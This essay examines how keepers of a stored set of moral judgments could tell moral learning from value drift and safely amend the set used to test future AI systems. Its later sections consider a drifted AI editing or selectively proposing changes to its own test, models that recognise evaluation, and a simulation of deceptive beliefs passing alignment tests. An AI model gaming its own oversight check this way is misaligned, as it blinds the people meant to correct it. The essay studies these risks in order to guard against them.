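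Critics object that people could reach an equilibrium that is coherent but nonsensical, or a different equilibrium every year. The order in which people consider cases also affects their judgments, which Forethought treats as a sign of drift. One experiment found this effect even in professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced it. Defenders answer that people who know about a bias can correct for it. Critics reply that a method that can accommodate every objection this way gives hardly any guidance.

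Rawls's method is harder to apply here because he describes people putting their own views in order, whereas keepers want to know whether someone else's views have gone wrong. A corrupted deliberation could reach a perfect equilibrium by discarding every stored judgment that conflicted with its principles. To notice this, the keepers would need a list of the discarded judgments, with the reason for each.

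### How thermometers came to correct the senses

In the history of temperature measurement, a new procedure overruled the evidence that first justified it. Before thermometers, people judged warmth by touch. The first instruments, called thermoscopes, showed only whether something was warmer or colder, and people trusted them because they mostly agreed with the senses. But a lake feels cold to a swimmer who has just dived in and mild a few minutes later, while the instrument shows no change. People learned to believe the instrument over their senses in such cases.

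The philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. He discussed it on The HPS Podcast, which describes it as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of inquiry to correct it. NYU course slides on Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* give the example of scratched glasses that still let their wearer see the scratches. Under Chang's principle of respect, inquirers begin by accepting an existing system of knowledge, though they may suspect that it has faults and need not accept all of it.

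Thermometers could correct the senses, but they also disagreed with each other. Instrument makers could mark 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at the boiling point, then divide the space between into equal degrees. Yet NYU's slides show that when a mercury thermometer made this way reads 50, an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one reads 26. Finding out which liquid expands evenly seems to require a thermometer that is already accurate.

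In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested types of thermometer by comparing thermometers of the same type with each other. If they disagreed under the same conditions, he could reject the type without knowing the true temperature. A developer could test a kind of deliberation the same way, by running it several times with separate groups. If the groups reach opposite conclusions on a case, at least one is wrong, whatever the truth is. Agreement would be weaker evidence for the method than disagreement would be against it.

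NYU quotes Chang's warning that thermometers are useful only if their fixed points really are fixed. But water in a very clean vessel can become several degrees hotter than its usual boiling point before it boils. Scientists kept the boiling point as a standard, but they had to specify it more carefully. Keepers might do the same with a stored rule against lying that turns out not to fit surprise parties.

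Chang's treatment of an experiment by Fahrenheit shows when repeated correction works. Fahrenheit wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two liquids, but the vessel's temperature affected the result. Ideally the vessel would start at the temperature of the mixture, which he was trying to find. Chang suggests starting the vessel at a guessed temperature, measuring the mixture, then setting the vessel to the measured temperature and repeating the experiment.

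Say the right answer is 60 degrees and the vessel accounts for a tenth of each reading:

reading = 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × vessel temperature

If the vessel starts at 50 degrees, the readings are 59, then 59.9, then 59.99. The bad guess soon stops mattering because fresh liquids account for nine-tenths of every reading. With the proportions reversed, 35% of the original error would remain after ten rounds. If each new deliberation takes most of its material from the previous one, it will correct inherited mistakes at a similarly slow rate, and if it takes all of it, it won't correct them at all.

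In *Iterative Explication*, Catherine Elgin argues that philosophers make progress in a similar way, by repeatedly refining their concepts. She adds that this process needs a criterion for what counts as better. Chang judges progress by virtues such as accuracy, consistency and the ability to predict new phenomena, because nobody can directly check closeness to the truth. Moral theories can be more or less consistent, but they have nothing quite like a successful prediction. That makes it harder to justify trusting a deliberation the way people came to trust thermometers.

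The history of thermometers still suggests which test should come first. People would have thrown away a thermoscope that showed July to be colder than January. Likewise, a deliberation should have to reproduce the clearest stored judgments before its verdict counts against the doubtful ones. This safeguard is only as reliable as the panel's sense of what is clear, and many slaveholders thought it was clearly acceptable to own people.

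### How the change came about

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of forum posts, Nora Ammann judges the legitimacy of a change in values by how it happened, not by whether the new values are good. Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann considers a change more legitimate the more the person directed it and the easier it was to slow, stop or redirect.

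Ammann illustrates this with people who come to love jazz. Daniel is so bored at a concert that he falls asleep, but he suspects he is missing something. He spends weeks listening carefully, free to stop at any time, until he loves the music. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. They end up with the same taste, but most people would see something wrong only in what happened to Elsa. Finley's case is harder, because a recommendation system keeps showing Finley jazz videos until, within weeks, Finley is obsessed. Nobody forced Finley to love jazz, but Finley didn't set out to love it either, and the company designed the system partly to make money.

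This criterion is attractive because people can apply it without first agreeing about the value of jazz. A developer could ask whether participants in a deliberation were free to leave, heard from opponents, and could later return to their old view.

Readers of the posts raised several difficulties. Some worthwhile changes may be unsafe to stop partway, like crossing a rope bridge. People constantly absorb values from friends and colleagues without choosing to, so it is hard to distinguish influence from manipulation. A series of free choices can also lead to a terrible result. Suppose a person is offered pills that each come with $1 million and make them slightly more like a murderer. Each pill they freely take makes the next one easier to accept.

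Ammann presents the criterion as a starting point and accepts that it would sometimes rule out good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful. It would also rule out some real improvements. Many white Southerners, for example, accepted integrated schools only after courts had imposed them. Legitimacy is therefore useful but inconclusive evidence about whether a change was learning. The criterion also applies more naturally to people than to AI models, which don't choose their own training.

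### One person who has changed their mind

An AI advisor that tries to help one person live by their own values faces a similar problem on a smaller scale. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, the Oxford philosopher Benjamin Lang (2025) calls it the Anchoring Problem. The advisor can "drop anchor" and hold the person to the values they began with, or "chase the horizon" and accept whatever they now say they want to be.

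A user who wanted to be a vegetarian might ask an advisor whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has cooked. The advisor reminds the user of the earlier aim, and the user says it no longer applies. Lang sees three possible explanations, each with a rough counterpart in a hybrid anchor. The advisor's record may have been wrong all along (a bad stored answer), the user may really have changed (moral learning), or the user may be making excuses (value drift).

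Saying "I never believed that" suggests a bad record, and "I no longer believe that" suggests a change, but a person making excuses could say either. Lang is suspicious when someone moves from finding a principle hard to live by to calling it too demanding, because worthwhile aims often seem too demanding when we have to make sacrifices for them. Feeling that one has betrayed oneself is another sign of weakness, but it can mislead. In *Huckleberry Finn*, Huck lies to protect Jim, who is escaping from slavery, and feels guilty because he has grown up believing that helping him is wrong.

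Lang proposes that the advisor and the user reason together. The advisor can't veto a change, but it can decline to update its record until it gets a good explanation. The user only has to defend the claim that their values have really changed, not the new values themselves. A sudden, important and poorly explained change needs a better explanation than a small one with an obvious cause. If the evidence is inconclusive, the advisor leaves its record unchanged and waits for more.

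Keepers could adopt this sliding burden of proof fairly easily. But questioning a whole society is harder than questioning one person, and the method is still a proposal. It relies on an advisor with very broad philosophical competence and users who don't simply defer to it.

### What a second procedure adds

A second procedure can help with the 40 unexplained cases. Suppose the keepers think, before looking further, that any one of them has a 30% chance of being moral learning and a 70% chance of being drift. They then ask a second procedure, perhaps a deliberation in another country that uses no AI. If the change is learning, there is a 60% chance that it will side with the first procedure against the panel. If the change is drift, there is only a 10% chance, because the second procedure would have to go wrong in the same way. When it does side with the first, the probability of learning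 is

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 72%

On average, 12 of the 40 cases would be learning and 28 would be drift. The second procedure would agree with the first in about 7.2 of the learning cases and 2.8 of the drift cases, so 72% of those 10 cases would be learning. In the other 30 cases it would agree with the panel, and the probability of learning would fall to 16%.

Now suppose the second procedure descends from the first. Its organisers trained their discussion software on transcripts of the earlier deliberation, so it often inherits the same errors. If it has a 50% chance of agreeing when the change is drift, the calculation becomes

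(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.18 / 0.53 = 34%

The related procedure agrees with the first on 21 of the 40 cases, about twice as often as the independent one does, but its agreement hardly changes the original estimate of 30%. Agreement is evidence of learning only to the extent that it is less likely under drift. An independent procedure agrees 60% of the time under learning and 10% under drift, while the related one agrees nearly as often under drift as under learning. Agreement from the independent procedure raises the estimate to 72%. Agreement from a third, fully independent procedure would raise it to 94%, but an exact copy of the second would leave it at 72%.

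The developer can partly test for independence by giving both procedures a few hundred cases whose answers nobody disputes. If the first makes 20 mistakes and the second repeats only 2 of them, the figure of 10% looks reasonable. If it repeats 10, 50% is closer. The two procedures might still share a bias that appears only in disputed cases, so this test can reveal dependence more easily than it can rule it out.

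The 40 cases are also not 40 separate pieces of evidence. If 25 changed because people now care less about privacy, those changes are probably all learning or all drift.

The starting figure of 30% is also a judgment. Keepers who began at 10% would reach 40% after the independent agreement, and those who began at 50% would reach 86%. Someone who almost always trusts the panel might begin at 1% and end at 6%. They may also suspect that whatever corrupted the first procedure has by now reached every other procedure, which would make agreement nearly as likely under drift as under learning. Keepers can reduce that suspicion by setting up the second procedure early and keeping it separate.

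### Criteria can change too

Judging a change in values requires a criterion, which is itself a value that can change. Lang considers letting each user choose the theory by which the advisor decides whether values have really changed. But a user may later want to revise that theory. If the advisor used the old theory to approve the revision, it would be discarding the theory that justified its approval. Lang concludes that an advisor can't be neutral about such theories. Its designers therefore have to choose one, and they may choose badly.

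Dale and Saad describe a similar problem for anyone who distrusts all inherited values. Such a person might tell an AI system to follow whatever moral theory is true. But preferring that instruction over others is itself a moral judgment, so an argument that undermines all moral judgments undermines it too.

Elgin is more willing to start with a crude criterion, provided that people can recognise improvements to it. That worked for temperature, but a society that had slowly come to prize obedience would also think it recognised improvements. If its keepers had inherited the rule that a change must be freely chosen, they might decide that only obedient people are capable of free choice. Storing Daniel's and Elsa's stories beside the rule to show what it meant might not help, because the keepers could read both and conclude that Elsa had been educated well.

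## Rules for amending a stored set of judgments

Keepers who decide that an old panel got a case wrong have to change the stored answer without making the whole set useless as a check. Nobody has yet spent decades checking AI against a set of moral judgments, so there are no past amendments to learn from. The nearest experience comes from people who correct AI benchmarks, replace medical reference materials or amend constitutions.

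Take a panel that answers 500 cases in 2026, and keepers who may amend the set every two years.

### Four reasons to change a case

The keepers may want to correct a recording error, retire a case that has leaked, add a case for a new question, or reverse a moral verdict. They should state which kind of change they are making, because each needs different evidence and different people's consent.

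Recording errors are the easiest to correct. Say the panel voted 41 to 9 that a nurse may not read a patient's diary, and a clerk stored the answer as "may". The ballots prove the mistake, so two people can fix it, working separately and without knowing how any AI system answered. They shouldn't put it to a vote, because voters could keep a typing error they liked. If the proof isn't in documents from 2026, the keepers are reversing a verdict and should follow the stricter rules for that.

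To retire an exposed case, testers need evidence of a leak, such as a copy of the case in a model's training data. They can decide this alone, since they aren't judging whether the stored answer is right. But they could claim a leak to get rid of an inconvenient case, so they should keep reporting how models answer retired cases. Agreement with those stored answers no longer means much, but a successor that contradicts an answer it has probably seen is worth investigating.

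New technology will raise questions the panel never considered, such as whether a family may switch off a digital copy of a dead parent. Before adding a case, keepers could ask several groups to work out the answer from the existing cases. If the groups disagree, a new panel, recruited like the first, should decide. Its answer reflects the values of its own time, so keepers need to date it and score it separately. If they add 10 cases a round to the original 500, the set doubles after 50 rounds. A successor that contradicts 50 of the original cases (10%) and agrees with all the new ones would then disagree with only 5% of the full set.

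Reversing a verdict should be the hardest kind of amendment to make. It should require finding a specific mistake in the panel's recorded reasons, such as a false belief about the facts, and support from a second procedure that is unlikely to share the first one's errors. It should also require the consent of a large majority, including people the verdict affects. Without them, a panel of husbands reviewing its own ruling on wives' wages would have the same financial interest as before. Once the original panel's members are dead, they can consent only through amendment rules they approved in 2026, before anyone knew which verdicts those rules would change.

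### What a correction does to old scores

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI models. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, but an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to a May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. People then checked the problems, and Epoch AI released a new version in June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

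Scores rose even though the models had not changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 17% on the hardest tier at its "xhigh" setting, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* lists a score of 32% on the corrected version. These scores correspond to about 8 of 48 private problems before the revision and 13 of 41 after it.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected tier, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That is 71 points above GPT-5.2's old score, but 15 of those points come from the revision. The ranking of the models stayed similar, but keepers can't count on that. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found that correcting tests in which AI systems turn questions into database queries reshuffled the rankings.

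Keepers can restore the comparison if they have saved the necessary replies and models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that its staff had already fixed two problems in January 2026. In one, the grading software was faulty, so the staff could regrade the models' existing answers. In the other, the problem itself was wrong, so they had to run the stronger models again. Keepers who change a stored answer can likewise rescore old replies, but if they reword a question, they need the old models to answer it again.

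### Errors that favour the model

Reviewers usually look for mistakes where a model has failed. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six benchmarks and found that most of the supposed model errors were flaws in the questions, the stored answers or the grading. On four of the six, they reviewed only questions where every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. This saves a lot of work, but it can't uncover a wrong stored answer that the model also gives.

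*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image recognition tests, found that correcting the labels changed 26% of a model's wrong answers to right, but also changed 13% of its right answers to wrong.

Suppose 40 of the 500 stored moral answers are wrong. A successor contradicts 25 of these and 25 correct ones, so it agrees with the set on 450 cases, or 90%. If keepers review only the disagreements, they fix 25 answers and agreement rises to 95%. If they review everything, they also fix the 15 wrong answers that the successor shares, and agreement is 92%. Keepers should therefore also review a random sample of the cases where the successor agrees with the stored answers.

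### What a 2% cap allows

A cap limits how much keepers can change in one round, as metrologists do by limiting changes in the official kilogram to 5 micrograms. A cap of 2% would let keepers replace 10 of the 500 cases each time. If they choose the cases at random, an original case has a 98% chance of surviving each round, and after n rounds the expected share of originals is

0.98ⁿ

This leaves 82% of the original cases after 10 rounds and 36%, or about 182 cases, after 50. At one round every two years, 50 rounds take a century. If the keepers replaced only original cases, none would be left by then.

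A cap therefore slows replacement but doesn't prevent it. An inspector who compares each version with the previous one finds 10 changes each time and never sees a reason for alarm. Comparing the fiftieth revision with the first version shows that about 318 of the original cases are gone. The inspector can then ask how many of those the keepers retired because of leaks and how many they reversed.

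The cap also counts cases regardless of subject. A faction that wanted AI systems to be free to deceive their overseers might need to reverse only the 10 cases about such deception, which it could do in one round. Keepers could limit this by adding a cap for each subject.

A cap makes no sense for recording errors, since correcting 42% of FrontierMath at 2% a round would have taken 21 rounds. Wrong verdicts are harder to handle. If 25 answers shared one prejudice about disabled patients, reversing them under the cap would take three rounds, and the set would contradict itself in the meantime. Keepers could suspend all 25 at once, so that they don't count for or against a successor until all are reversed. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of the AI benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, similarly puts disputed questions in a separate set.

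### Replacing leaked cases without replacing the values

If stored cases leak into training data, their keepers may have to replace them often. A similar problem affected SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether models could fix real software problems. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that scores increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen in training. The company recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that the best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months, and that OpenAI has since had to audit that test for flaws too.

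Medical laboratories have a method for replacing a standard while keeping its scale. To monitor patients on certain blood thinners, they measure how long blood plasma takes to clot after they add a reagent called thromboplastin. Batches differ in sensitivity, so manufacturers calibrate them against an international standard, a stock of freeze-dried ampoules that eventually runs out. Van der Helm, van Rijn and colleagues (2026) describe the latest replacement in *International collaborative study for the calibration of a proposed World Health Organization standard*. Eight operators in four laboratories tested fresh plasma with both the old and new materials. Their estimates of the new material's sensitivity ranged from 1.04 to 1.12, and the average, 1.08, became its official value.

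The new material didn't have to be identical to the old one, because the overlap made it possible to convert between them. But every earlier replacement had increased the uncertainty. To limit this, the organisers replaced two parallel standards with one and trained operators in a manual technique. That technique should remain usable for as long as the new stock lasts, at least 20 years, while commercial instruments would probably go out of production sooner.

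Moral cases need an overlap for another reason. If a panel in 2046 writes the replacements for leaked cases, its answers will reflect the values of 2046, and the keepers will have changed the set's values without formally reversing any judgment. They can measure this change by having the new panel also answer some of the retired cases. Suppose the panel gives the original answer on 94% of them. If every later panel also reverses 6% of its predecessor's verdicts and never changes one back, about 54% of the verdicts would still match the original after ten replacements (0.94¹⁰).

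A better precaution is to prepare spare cases at the start. If the 2026 panel answered 5,000 cases and the keepers sealed 4,500, they could replace leaked cases for a very long time without asking anyone for new judgments. Somebody has to keep the spares secret, though, and they can't cover new questions.

### A simulation of repeated alignment tests

Fresh questions might also catch bad values that the old ones missed. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) explored this in a simulation with no real AI models. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has two numbers, one for how good it looks on an alignment test and one for its true value to the world. A deceptive belief looks good but does harm. Models with higher test scores leave more descendants, which inherit their beliefs.

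The most important setting is ρ, the correlation between the two numbers. In the simplest version, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

R = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

This is 25% when test scores are uncorrelated with true value (ρ = 0), about 10% at ρ = 0.8, and zero at ρ = 1. After many generations, average true value ranged from −0.03 at ρ = 0 to 0.40 at ρ = 1, but average test scores were between 0.39 and 0.43 at every correlation, so someone who saw only the scores could not have told these populations apart.

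Later versions included mutation, which gives descendants some new beliefs, and tests that changed over time. Replacing questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered average true value by 0.06 and did not significantly change the scores. Better evaluators alone cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but scores fell and the gain in true value was not quite statistically significant. When Eicher combined new questions, better evaluators and mutation, true value rose by 0.12, the deceptive share fell by 8.7 points, and scores did not fall significantly.

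Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so it is unclear how much the new questions contributed to the combined result. The simulation also assumes that evaluators improve, by raising ρ, without showing how they could. Its models can't memorise answers, so the results are not evidence against replacing leaked cases. But they give some reason to doubt that new questions help much if their writers are no better at recognising bad values.

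### Comparing the rules

Most of the available rules come from working systems.

| Rule | Origin | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions fixed in advance | Working systems: laboratory comparisons | Nobody can pick a rule to suit a result | The conditions may not fit later problems |
| Cap per round | Working system: the kilogram | Prevents sudden replacement | Wrong verdicts last longer |
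| Delay and a second vote | Working systems: some constitutions, such as Sweden's | A temporary majority can't act alone | Wrong verdicts last longer |
| Overlap of old and new sets | Working systems: reading tests, thromboplastin | Separates a change of test from a change in the model | Twice the testing |
| Held-out cases | Working systems: reading tests, FrontierMath | Models can't learn the answers | Outsiders can't inspect the cases |
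| Supermajority | Working systems: constitutions | A small faction can't change verdicts | A minority can block improvements |
| Keeping every old version | Working systems: FrontierMath, OpenAI's Model Spec | Shows the total change | More material to keep secret |
| Bar on the checked AI | Suggestion | The AI can't rewrite its own test | Errors that only the AI notices remain |

Requiring both a supermajority and a second vote gives strong protection against bad reversals. Suppose a panel of 30 people is chosen at random from a population in which 40% favour a bad reversal, and nobody changes their mind during the discussion. Supporters have about a 10% chance of holding a simple majority on the panel, but only a 0.3% chance of holding the 20 seats needed for two-thirds. If they try again every round, their chance of reaching two-thirds at least once rises to about 13% over 50 rounds. Requiring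 a second random panel to agree two years later makes success very unlikely even over a century.

The same rules also obstruct good changes. If 60% of the population favour a justified reversal, it has a 29% chance of winning two-thirds of one panel and about an 8% chance of doing so on two in a row. Courts and legislatures face the same trade-off, and no choice of rules avoids it. For verdicts that permit serious harm, keepers could make suspension easier than reversal, for example by requiring only a simple majority. This easier rule should not cover verdicts that forbid something, because a faction could then use it to switch off protections.

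### Should the AI help to amend its own test?

An AI system whose values have drifted will probably regard its own answers as corrections of the panel's. If it can edit the stored set, it can change the answers so that it passes. It still has a good deal of influence if it can only propose amendments. If the set contained 40 wrong answers, for example, the system could report the 25 it disagrees with and leave out the 15 it shares. Some models already recognise when people are testing them, and such a model could also realise that it is helping to write its next test.

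The argument against a bar is that AI systems find mistakes people miss. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 theorems into a language that a computer can check, and reviewed the translations. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes in 11 of them, and people verified each finding before making any changes. A strict bar would have left those 11 translations wrong. AI reviewers also miss mistakes, and in *Hard or Mislabeled?* they overlooked about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found.

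Mathematicians could confirm the mistakes once the AI had pointed them out, but people may not be able to check a moral argument in the same way. This matters most if AI comes to understand moral questions better than people do. A successor might correctly argue that some kind of software can suffer, and a bar would keep people from hearing the argument while the suffering went on. But a successor with bad values could produce an equally convincing argument for a false conclusion, and people might be unable to tell the two apart. A complete bar would also be hard to enforce, since panel members could consult the same AI at home.

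A reasonable compromise is to let the AI give evidence but not choose the cases for review, vote or edit the set. For example, it could show that the panel relied on a false claim about pain in fish, and biologists could check this. Keepers could also ask preserved older models to argue the other side. The compromise fails when nobody can follow the arguments, because the voters would then be trusting the system they are supposed to check. Keepers could then suspend the case, but the old verdict may have been right, or the delay may be doing harm.

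### Who controls the amending body

Random selection protects a panel only if the selection is actually random. If a government or company appoints 10 members of a 30-member panel each round, after two rounds it controls the two-thirds needed for a reversal. It can also gain control more quietly by deciding what counts as a recording error, which cases come up for review, or who may see the evidence.

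FrontierMath is an ordinary example of such influence. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned the first 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to show them to others, but it may test any model and publish the results. It also withholds some solutions from OpenAI, which lets it check whether OpenAI's models have an unfair advantage. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out ones. On the hardest tier, it did better on the held-out problems, solving 55% of them and 25% of the others. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that neither difference is statistically significant.

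There is no evidence here that OpenAI misused its access. But an outsider who wanted to check whether a correction favoured OpenAI's models would need OpenAI's permission to see the problem. For a set of moral judgments, the developer shouldn't own the cases, and several institutions in different countries should hold complete copies.

Separating investigation from approval also helps. According to WHO's *Providing International biological reference standards*, a collaborating centre coordinates the study of a proposed standard, and a separate expert committee makes the recommendation. A developer's staff could likewise gather evidence for a reversal while an independent panel decides. Publishing a reason for every edit makes capture easier to notice afterwards. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test of how well models read long documents, comes with the original file, the corrected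 one and a record of each correction. If cases still in use must stay secret, keepers could publish the records for retired cases and show the rest to outside auditors.

### When nobody understands the old cases

Even honest keepers may lose the knowledge they need to interpret the cases. Someone in 2126 who has never seen a sealed letter might not understand why the panel forbade a landlord to steam one open. They would take the judgment for a rule about paper, and think that a successor that read everybody's messages complied with it.

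Climate scientists have a similar problem with old temperature records, which are hard to interpret if nobody knows where the thermometer stood or when someone replaced it. The Global Climate Observing System's *About Essential Climate Variables* tells scientists to document instruments, sites and methods, and to treat this information "with the same care as the data themselves". For moral cases, the equivalent would include the panel's instructions, its reasons and dissents, and what its members believed about the facts.

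The panel could also write a short comprehension test for each case. For the sealed letter, one question might be whether the tenant would have minded if the landlord had read only the address. Later readers would have to pass the test before they could vote on a reversal. If most of them fail, the keepers should look for better background material, and if that doesn't help, retire the case as unreadable and leave its verdict unchanged.

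The rules of 2026 should also state when too few readable cases remain for the set to serve as a check. Otherwise, keepers could go on reporting 98% agreement with a set of judgments that hardly anyone understands.
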